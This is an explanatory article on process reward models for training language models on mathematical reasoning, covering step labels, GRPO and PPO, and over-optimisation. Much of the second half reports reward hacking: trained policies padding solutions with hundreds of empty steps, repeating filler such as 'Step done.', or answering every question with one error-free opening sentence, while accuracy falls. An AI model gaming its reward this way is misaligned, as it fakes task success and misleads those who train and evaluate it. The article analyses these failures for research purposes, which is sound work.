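# Why process reward models are fragile: over-optimisation, outcome anchoring and sign consistency in step-level reward learning

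## Step-level and outcome rewards in the training of language models

A process reward model (PRM) scores each intermediate step of a solution, given the question and the steps so far. Researchers build PRMs mostly for mathematics and other tasks in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They use the scores to select the best of many sampled solutions, and to reward the language model during reinforcement learning for each step that scores well.

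Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, 2022) made the first thorough comparison between feedback on each step and feedback on the final answer alone, using GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023) repeated the comparison on harder problems with far more human labels. They studied only selection and deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. Wang, Li and colleagues (*Math-Shepherd*, 2023) then replaced the human labellers with an automatic procedure and used the resulting PRM to provide rewards in training.

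Training on step scores goes wrong much more easily than using them to select answers. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* that adding a PRM to a correctness reward could leave a model worse at mathematics than the correctness reward alone, because the model learned to repeat needless steps that scored well. This is a case of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a flaw in the reward instead of by doing the task.

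### Steps, answers and credit

Gao and colleagues write a solution $s$ to a question $q$ as a list of $K$ steps, $s^{(1)}, \dots, s^{(K)}$, and call the first $k$ steps the prefix $p^{(k)}$. The policy is the language model being trained. Uesato and colleagues treat each step as one action, which the policy produces from the problem and the steps so far. A trajectory is one complete sampled solution.

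Step-level rewards require a way to mark where each step ends, and there is no agreed unit. Developers use rule-based detectors, strict output formats or special marker tokens. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned their model to put each step on its own line. When line breaks mark the steps, the policy's output determines how many steps a solution has. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes methods that merge adjacent steps and others that place the boundaries according to the model's confidence.

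An outcome reward is a single reward for the whole solution, usually 1 if the final answer passes a check and 0 if it does not. The simplest check is exact match, which requires the final answer to equal the reference answer. It suits GSM8K because every answer is an integer, so a string comparison is enough. An outcome reward model (ORM) instead learns to predict whether the answer is right, which is useful when no reference answer is available.

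Under exact match, a solution that reaches the right number by wrong reasoning still earns the full reward. Uesato and colleagues therefore reported both the share of final answers that were wrong and the trace error, which is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contained at least one wrong step.

The larger limitation is that a single final reward does not identify which step was responsible for it. A ten-step solution with a wrong answer may have failed at the second step or at the tenth, and the reward is 0 either way. Lightman and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem and point out that it is worse on hard problems, where most sampled solutions contain an error somewhere and another "wrong" label adds little information. Step labels show where the first mistake occurred and that the steps before it were correct. A final reward of 0 can hide many correct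 steps. In their data, only 14.2 per cent of the solutions ended in a correct answer, but 73.1 per cent of the labelled steps were correct (the labellers mostly stopped at the first bad step, which raises that share).

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes exact match, which is a programmatic check, from a PRM, which is a learned verifier whose judgements are predictions. Replacing exact match with a PRM gives finer feedback, but it reintroduces at the step level the vulnerability to gaming that programmatic checks had removed at the outcome level.

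### Where step labels come from

A PRM learns from labelled steps, and the oldest source of labels is people. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a generated solution, and asked for the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that contains incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. All earlier steps counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. They dropped about a fifth of the data, which came from annotators who disagreed too often or from ambiguous problems, and kept 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

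Lightman and colleagues built a much larger dataset, PRM800K, with about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get the most from each label, they mainly showed annotators solutions that their current best PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Annotators labelled each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct, reasonable and easy to verify; a positive step also made progress towards the solution; any other step was negative. When the researchers turned the labels into scores for ranking solutions, they got the best results by counting neutral steps as positive, so a correct step that makes no progress can score as well as a decisive one.

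Human labels are slow and expensive to collect. The main substitute is to sample continuations. Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and they estimate that potential by trial. A second language model, the completer, takes the solution as far as step $i$ and finishes it $N$ times; exact match then checks each of the $N$ answers $a_j$ against the reference $a^*$. The soft label is the success rate,

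$$y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*],$$

and the hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. If three of eight continuations reach the right answer, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

Wang and colleagues used eight continuations and trained on hard labels, because two label tokens fit into an ordinary language-modelling pipeline. The hard rule is lenient because it labels a prefix "good" if at least one continuation succeeds. A prefix from which the completer succeeds only one time in ten has a chance of $1 - 0.9^8$, or about 57 per cent, of being labelled "good".

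*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trains models to write software tests that reveal bugs. It adjusts the earlier rule by labelling a step positive when the step's success rate is high enough relative to that of the preceding prefix. The researchers manually checked 450 step labels and corrected 46, about one in ten.

Labelling steps with sampled continuations still requires a reference answer for every training question. An alternative is a judge model, a capable language model that reads the solution and grades each step without a reference answer, often against a written rubric. The rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025) reserves its top grade, GOOD, for steps that are correct, verifiable, appropriate in context and insightful. Correct but redundant steps, such as restatements of earlier information, get the middle grade, OK. *ScalePRM*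 (2025) has a model verify each step several times independently and combines the verdicts into one label, so it needs neither human labels nor reference answers.

The reliability of such judges varies with the kind of step. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for systems that search documents before answering, using QwQ-32B to label the steps. The researchers graded 50 trajectories by hand and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84 per cent of steps. In an audit that used frontier models, agreement was 0.82 on steps that state an answer, 0.52 on search steps and 0.12 on intermediate reasoning steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The paper attributes the last figure to the subjectivity of judging whether a thought adds useful information, and notes that such steps made up only a tenth of the audit. In mathematics, though, nearly every step is an intermediate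 reasoning step, so the lowest figure is the most relevant to PRMs for mathematical work.

Step labels can also come from formal tools where the subject allows it. *LeanPRM* (2026) lists an earlier method whose labels come from Z3, an automated solver, and Isabelle, a proof assistant.

### What a step score means

Liu and colleagues divide PRMs by whether their labels express correctness (whether the step is right) or value (whether a solution that begins this way will probably succeed). Human labels usually measure correctness, while labels from sampled continuations measure value.

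A step's correctness and its value often agree, but the cases where they differ matter for training. A correct step has low value if it belongs to an approach that the model cannot finish. A step can also contain a mistake that a strong completer notices and repairs, which leaves its value high. Value also depends on which solver continues the solution, so the same prefix has a higher value with a better solver.

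Step correctness is defined in two ways. The PRM of Uesato and colleagues predicts whether all the steps so far are correct, so after one major mistake the target for every later step is "incorrect", even if that step is sound on its own. The *VersaPRM* rubric allows a step after a mistake to be GOOD, for instance because it corrects the mistake. Models trained under these two rules would score the second half of a failed solution quite differently. Liu and colleagues also describe hybrids with two outputs, one for the correctness of the step and one for its chance of leading to a correct solution.

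A score of 0.9 on its own therefore says little until one knows the label behind it.

### From rewards to updates

Reinforcement learning turns rewards into changes in the policy. The most common family of methods, policy gradients, rests on a simple idea: sample some actions, see how they turned out, then make the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual estimate of the direction in which to move the policy's parameters $\theta$ as

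$$g \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M} \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $M$ is the number of sampled actions, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. For a language model, the state is the text so far. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction that makes the action more likely. The advantage $\hat A_t$ estimates how much better the action did than a baseline. The update raises the action's probability when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative, and a larger magnitude makes the update stronger.

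The advantage starts from the return, the total reward credited to a step. Normally this is the sum of the rewards from that step onward,

$$G_k = r_k + r_{k+1} + \dots + r_K.$$

For a three-step solution with step rewards 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the return at the second step is 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7. If the only reward is an outcome reward at the end, every step has the same return, 1 or 0, so the return can't distinguish good steps from bad ones. This is the credit-assignment problem. Subtracting a baseline from the return gives the advantage, and the two most widely used algorithms in this literature differ mainly in how they compute the baseline.

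Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method of Schulman and colleagues, usually uses a critic, a second network that learns to predict the return from each state. PPO also limits how far each update can go by removing the incentive to push the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2.

A critic can recover some step-level credit from a final reward alone. If its predicted chance of success falls from 0.8 to 0.3 across one step, an advantage estimate that looks only one step ahead gives that step an advantage of −0.5. The critic predicts much the same quantity as a value-type PRM, but the algorithm uses the critic's prediction as a baseline for comparing rewards, whereas a PRM's score normally becomes part of the reward that the policy is trained to increase.

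Critics are costly, however. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that the critic is typically about as large as the policy, and that it is hard to make accurate at every token (the word fragments in which language models write) when only the last token receives a reward. The paper's alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), drops the critic. For each question the policy writes a group of $G$ solutions, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. With $R_i$ as the reward of solution $i$, its advantage is

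$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Group normalisation scores each solution relative to the others sampled for the same problem, and every token of a solution gets the same advantage $\hat A_i$. If all the solutions in a group are right, or all are wrong, their advantages are zero and the group provides no learning signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains with correctness as the only reward, keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

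GRPO can also use step rewards. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* describes, a PRM scores each step of every solution in a group, and the algorithm normalises these scores using their mean and standard deviation across the group. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end of the solution.

When a reliable answer check exists, the natural plan is to use both signals. Gao and colleagues state the combined objective, which with a PRM as the dense reward becomes

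$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Correct}(q,s) + \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} r(q, p^{(k)})\right].$$

$\text{Correct}(q,s)$ is the outcome reward, $r(q, p^{(k)})$ is the PRM's score for step $k$, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the step scores. With $\alpha = 0$, only the outcome counts. The full objective also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the policy before reinforcement learning. The step scores are summed, so the total depends on both the number of steps and their quality.

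### Four solutions to one question

In an invented example, a policy writes four solutions to the same question. A PRM scores every step between 0 and 1, and exact match checks each final answer.

| Solution | Step scores | Final answer | Outcome reward | Outcome-only advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | correct | 1 | +1 |
| B | 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | correct | 1 | +1 |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | wrong | 0 | −1 |
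| D | 0.95 seven times, then 0.3 | wrong | 0 | −1 |

A is short and clean. B reaches the right answer, but its middle steps are doubtful. C begins well and fails at its last step. D is padded with seven steps that are easy to approve of, followed by a poor step and a wrong answer.

The last column comes from group normalisation of the outcome rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantage of A and B is (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and that of C and D is (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. (Some software divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when it computes the standard deviation, which gives ±0.87 and changes nothing else.)

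This PRM works for selecting solutions. Wang and colleagues rank solutions by their lowest step score, which puts the two correct ones, A (0.8) and B (0.5), ahead of the two wrong ones, D (0.3) and C (0.2).

Training on outcomes alone ignores the step scores. The step in B that the PRM scores at 0.5 gets +1, the same as B's best steps. The first two steps of C score 0.9 each but get −1, the same as the step that ruined the solution. D gets no credit for its seven approved steps because its final answer is wrong.

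## Over-optimisation: scores that rise while accuracy does not

A PRM that ranks four given solutions correctly can still be a poor training target. Selection only chooses among solutions the policy already generates, whereas reinforcement learning moves the policy towards whatever the PRM scores highly, which may include text unlike anything in the PRM's training data.

Over-optimisation is training past the point where true performance stops rising with the learned score. Researchers call the learned score a proxy because it stands in for something harder to measure. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which raising the proxy must lower the true reward. The first definition also covers runs in which true performance stays flat, as it does in some of the PRM results below.

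### Proxy reward and true reward

The standard picture of over-optimisation comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements would have been too expensive to collect throughout training, so the researchers replaced the human with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

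They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, which expresses how far the policy's output probabilities have moved. With $d$ as the square root of that divergence, two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The first applies to best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The second applies to reinforcement learning. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets the rate at which further optimisation erodes it. With invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = 2.5$ with a gold reward of 1.25 and falls back to zero at $d = 5$.

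Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. A larger policy started with a higher gold score but peaked at almost the same divergence. Penalising divergence worked much like stopping earlier. It did not improve the gold score available at a given divergence, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

All of these models scored whole responses for general quality, so the curve is only indirect evidence about PRMs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad and colleagues added the effect of data, showing that the best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the permitted divergence. When data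 is the limiting factor, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises that gain by only about 41 per cent, because $\log M$ merely doubles. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback also helps, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the benefit shrinks with each round.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement as alternatives to a rise followed by a fall. A run in *Better Call Reward* (2026), which trained a model on legal questions with GRPO and no PRM, looks like an early decline. Between training steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.500 to 0.333. By the end of training, answers had more citations, more legal jargon and 86 more words on average. The KL divergence at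 step 45 was only about 0.007, so a small divergence does not guarantee that accuracy has held up.

### Noise, instability and faulty checks

Three other problems can look like over-optimisation, and each calls for a different remedy.

One is a scorer that is noisy but unbiased. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$ that averages zero. If both are normally distributed, Gao, Schulman and Hilton show that the expected true reward of a response with proxy score $\hat x$ is

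$$\mu + \lambda(\hat x - \mu), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Z^2}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average true reward, and $\lambda$ is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the true reward rather than noise. When the noise varies as much as the true reward, $\lambda$ is one half. A response that scores 2 points above the mean on the proxy then has a true reward only 1 point above the mean, on average. The proxy overstates the gain, but the true reward still rises with the proxy score on average, so noise of this kind cannot make performance fall.

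A constant error is even less harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant is miscalibrated but still ranks every output correctly. This holds when each solution gets a single score, but when training sums step scores, a positive constant added to each step rewards extra steps. Errors do damage when they depend on behaviour, because the policy can learn to produce whatever the scorer overrates.

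Over-optimisation differs from unstable optimisation, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists separately from reward hacking. Updates that are too large or too erratic can ruin a policy, and the proxy score then usually falls along with other measures of performance. In an over-optimised run, the algorithm works as intended and the proxy score rises.

Reward exploitation and training instability can be hard to tell apart during a run. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose reward included separate points for searching, citing sources and following a format. The reward stayed at about 0.50 while exact match fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. The collapse recurred after the developers doubled the maximum response length, which suggested that the reward was the cause rather than the length limit. Exploiting a reward can also cause instability. *Real-Time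 Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy produced more and more of them until training collapsed.

The third problem is that the outcome check can be wrong. If exact match rejects correct answers, a good scorer will seem to overrate them. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of solutions in which mathematicians marked the first wrong step, gives some idea of how common this is. In fewer than 1 per cent of cases, the annotators found no error but the final answer disagreed with the reference. Most of these cases were Olympiad-level problems.

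The opposite mistake was far more common. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5 per cent on GSM8K and 51.8 per cent on Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets, contained a wrong step. A PRM should give such a solution a low score, even though exact match marks it correct. On hard problems, then, the outcome reward is itself only a proxy for sound reasoning. A faulty check can hide or exaggerate a gap between score and accuracy, but there is no obvious reason why it would produce one that widens as the PRM's score rises.

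### How a PRM comes to be wrong

Step labels are one source of error. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on three kinds of step label. They tested each PRM on ProcessBench and on choosing the best of eight sampled solutions. The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of how often the PRM finds the first error in a flawed solution and how often it accepts a correct one.

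| Source of step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy of best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |

PRMs trained on human labels detected errors best and needed the least data, but the ranking reversed when the PRMs were used to select solutions, and none of them beat majority vote (66.2). Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to flawed solutions that reach correct answers. A PRM that misses the flaws loses no points on the selection test, while a stricter one may. Good selection results are therefore weak evidence that a PRM can detect flawed steps.

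The researchers then kept only the solutions for which the judge model's label and the label from sampled continuations matched on where the error was. About 40 per cent survived. For the rest, at least one of the two labels was wrong. A PRM trained on the smaller set did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels.

Labels from sampled continuations probably contain systematic errors, because completers are likely to repair some kinds of mistake much more often than others. Wrong steps of those kinds get good labels more often, so the PRM can learn to score them highly and train the policy to produce them. Other labelling methods may do better. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports a PRMBench score almost 22 per cent higher with labels based on how strongly a step points to the reference answer than with labels from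 sampled continuations.

Some PRMs also rely heavily on the final answer. Several that Zhang and colleagues examined, including Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM, gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40 per cent of solutions. Such a model behaves partly like an ORM, and its scores for earlier steps do less to separate good solutions from bad ones.

PRMs make more errors outside their training distribution. ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions, written by twelve language models, to problems ranging from grade-school to Olympiad level. Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM had an F1 of 59.0 on GSM8K, 48.0 on MATH, 19.3 on OlympiadBench and 19.2 on Omni-MATH. On Omni-MATH, it found the first error in only 13.6 per cent of flawed solutions and accepted only 32.8 per cent of correct ones. Part of this drop may come from the test procedure, because Zheng and colleagues used only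 GSM8K to set the Skywork models' cut-off between "correct" and "wrong".

PRMs trained on sampled continuations generalise poorly, for two likely reasons. Their labels depend on the model that generated the continuations, so they may not suit steps from other models. Language models also often reach the right answer through wrong steps on hard problems, which corrupts the labels for those problems.

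Better labels narrow the gap but do not close it. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the PRM that Zhang and colleagues built from their filtered data, scored 82.4 on GSM8K and 66.3 on Omni-MATH. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) includes a comparison in which Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall result on ProcessBench.

Reinforcement learning also shifts the distribution of outputs that the reward model scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. As the policy learns to write longer answers, it reaches lengths at which this is no longer true, but the score keeps rising. They think errors of this kind caused most of the fall in their gold reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, makes the more general point that a reward model can be accurate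 on average and still fail, because optimisation concentrates on the outputs that it overrates most.

A PRM may overrate fluent text, because judging whether a step sounds reasonable is easier than noticing that nothing before it supports it. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 scored 0.941 at classifying steps as valid or invalid but 0.825 at finding the first unsupported step. GPT-4o scored 0.479 and 0.160 on the same tasks. Both are general language models used as judges, not PRMs, but a PRM trained on labels from such judges could inherit the weakness.

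### Testing and training against two PRMs

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested the role of fluency directly in *Reward Under Attack*. They first edited existing solutions and measured how the scores from PRMs in the Skywork and Qwen families changed. The Skywork models estimate the chance of success, so the researchers used the last step's score as the score for the whole solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is trained to find the first error, so they used its lowest step score.

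GPT-4o made eight kinds of edit to ProcessBench solutions. Four changed only the style, by rephrasing, adding words, removing words or reordering text within a step. The other four damaged the logic or its connection to the question, by pairing a solution with an unrelated question, changing the numbers in the question, inserting an unfounded assumption or removing the question. Automated checks and manual review then removed the edits that had not worked as intended.

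Changes of style barely affected the scores from either 7-billion-parameter PRM. The average change was between −0.01 and −0.04, and the great majority of solutions had their scores change by less than 0.1. Corrupted logic had larger but inconsistent effects. Changing the numbers in the question lowered the Qwen score by 0.85 on average and the Skywork score by 0.45. An unfounded assumption lowered the Qwen score by 0.78 but the Skywork score by only 0.15, although many of the corrupted solutions kept high Qwen scores.

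The results for unrelated questions are hard to interpret. According to the paper's text, Skywork reliably penalised the mismatch and Qwen mostly missed it, but the table of averages shows a larger drop for Qwen (0.32 against 0.20). It is safer to conclude that neither PRM reliably detected every kind of corruption. Text constructed to raise the score could also make the smallest Skywork PRM rate flawed solutions highly, but the two larger PRMs were much more resistant.

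In the training experiment, Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on problems from AIME 2024, an American competition for strong school students. The only reward was a PRM's score, which came from Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM in one run and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in the other. The experiment used no hostile text.

With the Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy stayed near 0 and peaked at 3 to 4 per cent. The policy wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy dropped to 0. The policy had stopped solving problems and answered every question with the same opening sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

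The second result follows from the lowest-step rule, which sets each solution's reward to its lowest step score. An opening sentence makes no mathematical claim, so it contains no error, and a solution consisting only of that sentence has no weak step. Suppose we add a fifth solution, E, to the four in the earlier example, and E is just one such sentence, with a score of 1.0. Its reward is therefore 1.0.

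| Solution | Final answer | Lowest step score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.8 | +0.80 |
| B | correct | 0.5 | −0.20 |
| C | wrong | 0.2 | −1.20 |
| D | wrong | 0.3 | −0.86 |
| E | none | 1.0 | +1.46 |

The mean is 0.56 and the standard deviation about 0.30. The empty solution, E, gets the largest advantage, and training makes the correct solution B less likely. As E becomes more common, it displaces A as well. The PRM correctly scores E's sentence as free of errors. The collapse occurs because training rewards the absence of errors as if it were success, so a more accurate detector of wrong steps would not have prevented it.

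### How much of the gain was style

When a policy's score rises but its accuracy stays flat, it is unclear what the policy has learned. To find out, Tiwari and colleagues took the policy trained with the Skywork PRM and rephrased its solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which had not been used in training. They reasoned that rewording a solution should not change its score if the score depended on the mathematics.

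The untrained policy's solutions had an average score of 0.246 and the trained policy's 0.641, a gain of 0.395. After rephrasing, the trained policy's solutions averaged 0.472. The drop of 0.169 is the part of the gain that depended on wording:

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 0.43.$$

Tiwari and colleagues therefore attribute 43 per cent of the gain to style and the remaining 0.226 to content.

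The calculation assumes that rephrasing only removes the style acquired in training. Rephrasing might lower any solution's score a little, but the study did not rephrase the untrained policy's solutions as a control. If rephrasing lowered every score by 0.02, the average drop in the static test of the larger Skywork PRM, style would account for 0.149 of the gain, or 38 per cent. The calculation could also underestimate style's share, because a rephrased solution keeps its length, order and general air of thoroughness, all of which the test counts as content.

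Accuracy on the training problems hardly moved, so the "content" part of the gain, which survived rephrasing, may also reflect features that have little to do with correct mathematics. The 43 per cent is best read as a rough estimate of how much of the gain depended on wording alone.

### Static robustness and behaviour under training

Changes in style hardly affected the PRMs' scores in the static test, yet a good part of the reward during training appeared to come from style. One possible reason is that the static test used Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM, while the training run and the rephrasing test used the 1.5-billion-parameter version, which may be more sensitive to style.

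The edits may also have been too mild. GPT-4o reworded ordinary mathematical prose into more ordinary mathematical prose, without trying to raise the score. Training samples many wordings and reinforces those that score best, so over thousands of samples it can reach styles that no editor would have thought to test. An average change near zero is weak evidence of how those styles would score.

Group normalisation can also amplify small preferences. Suppose four solutions to a hard problem are all wrong, and a PRM scores three of them at 0.20 and the fourth, which differs only in style, at 0.24. The mean is 0.21 and the standard deviation about 0.017, so the fourth solution gets an advantage of about +1.73. A difference of 0.04, well within the range that counted as robust in the static test, therefore produces a strong update. Style matters less when the solutions also differ in quality,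 so the effect should be greatest on problems the policy cannot solve.

The published results can't distinguish between these explanations. Running the static edits on the smaller Skywork PRM and rephrasing the untrained policy's solutions would help. Liu and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion in their survey, that accuracy on static tests may not predict how a reward model behaves in reinforcement learning.

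The policy in these training runs solves at most about one AIME problem in thirty, so it rarely produces a correct solution for training to reinforce. An exact-match reward would have had trouble too, because a group in which every answer is wrong gives no learning signal. Tiwari and colleagues report no comparison run with an outcome reward. Their result is good evidence of what two PRMs reward when the policy rarely finds correct solutions, but it does not show that the same PRMs would fail with a policy that already solves half its problems.

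The experiment was also narrow. AIME has only 30 problems a year, and a small set of prompts makes it easier for a policy to learn a single trick. Two PRMs are too few to represent the field, and neither run included a reward for correct answers. Gao, Xu and colleagues had earlier found that a PRM can make training worse even when combined with a correctness reward, which suggests that the problem also occurs under less extreme conditions.

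### Long and plausible wrong answers

Step scores can also favour wrong solutions in subjects other than mathematics. In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models on Verifiable Rewards*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) looked for the same incentive in MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many fields. They did not train a policy but analysed about 84,000 stored solutions to 5,750 questions from the VersaPRM dataset, which labels each line of reasoning +1 or −1.

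For each solution, they added the line labels to an outcome reward of 1 for a correct answer, then found the highest-scoring solution to each question. A wrong solution with ten approved lines scores 10, while a correct one with four approved lines scores 4 + 1 = 5, so training on these totals would favour the wrong solution.

Correct solutions with the highest total for their question made up 7.4 per cent of all solutions, and wrong ones made up 3.2 per cent, so about 30 per cent of the top-scoring solutions were wrong. Another 44.8 per cent of all solutions were correct but scored below the highest total. That figure overstates the danger, because many of these solutions may have scored lower only than a longer correct one, which would encourage length but not wrong answers.

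Forbes and colleagues describe the wrong solutions that the reward favours as particularly long and plausible chains of reasoning. Their analysis measures an incentive in stored labels, so it does not show whether a policy in training would find such solutions. But the incentive can arise without unusual text or mislabelled steps. If each step earns a point and a correct answer earns only one, a long wrong solution can outscore a short correct one.

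## Adding up step scores: why length and repetition pay

A long wrong solution can outscore a short correct one, even when good steps score only a fraction of a point each. According to *Save the Good Prefix* (2026), most methods that train a policy with a PRM treat each step's score as a reward and maximise the cumulative return over the whole solution. If all the scores are positive, every extra step raises the sum, even if it doesn't help solve the problem.

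In the four-solution example, suppose each solution's reward is its outcome reward plus the sum of its step scores, with a weight of 1 on the scores.

| Solution | Final answer | Sum of step scores | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 2.60 | 3.60 | −0.40 |
| B | correct | 3.70 | 4.70 | +0.22 |
| C | wrong | 2.00 | 2.00 | −1.28 |
| D | wrong | 6.95 | 6.95 | +1.47 |

The mean total is 4.31 and the standard deviation is 1.80. Training now makes the clean, correct solution A less likely and the padded, wrong solution D much more likely. B has a higher total than A only because it has five steps and A has three, even though two of B's steps are doubtful.

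A larger outcome reward postpones the problem. If a correct answer earns 5, A's total rises to 7.60 and D's stays at 6.95, so A ranks above D again. One more padding step worth 0.95 raises D to 7.90, ahead of A. Padding can outweigh any fixed outcome reward as long as the policy can keep adding steps with positive scores.

Discounting, which shrinks later rewards, limits the sum. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, an endless run of steps worth 0.95 each has a return of 0.95/(1 − 0.9) = 9.5. That is still far more than a correct answer worth 1, and discounting also makes the final answer's reward count for less in the return from early steps.

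### Padding in a trained policy

Gao and colleagues observed the effect of this incentive when they used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, and tested it on MATH, a set of competition maths problems. Their PRM had the same base model and learned from hard labels based on eight sampled continuations per step.

The untrained model solved 24.90 per cent of the test problems with greedy decoding, in which a model always writes its most probable next token. Training on correctness alone raised this to 30.58 per cent. When the researchers added the summed PRM scores to the correctness reward, accuracy fell to 11.16 per cent after one epoch (one pass through the training data), less than half that of the untrained model.

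Over the same period, solutions grew much longer and had more steps. One solution, to a question about the tenth term of a sequence, opens with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula". These contain no mathematics, yet the PRM scored them between 0.93 and 0.98. The final steps are each a single word or symbol and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The solution's return was 146.42. A step can earn at most 1 and a correct answer earned 5, so the solution must have had at least 142 steps.

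The PRM overrated the opening steps of this solution, and a more accurate PRM might have scored them lower. It gave the closing steps low scores, but any positive score adds to the total, so the policy still gained by writing them. A more accurate PRM would remove this gain only if it lowered those scores to zero.

Gao and colleagues also tested repetition directly by editing an existing solution and comparing its return with the original's. One edit added nonsense steps such as "Step done." at the end, and another repeated a step from the middle. When the PRM scores were summed, both edits raised the return by a large amount, and the return kept growing as more steps were inserted.

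### Negative scores and stopping early

If most step rewards are negative, the policy instead gains by writing less. *Process Advantage Signal Shaping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the two cases a "cumulative trap". Summing the rewards from each step onward either inflates length or cuts exploration short, depending on the sign of the signal.

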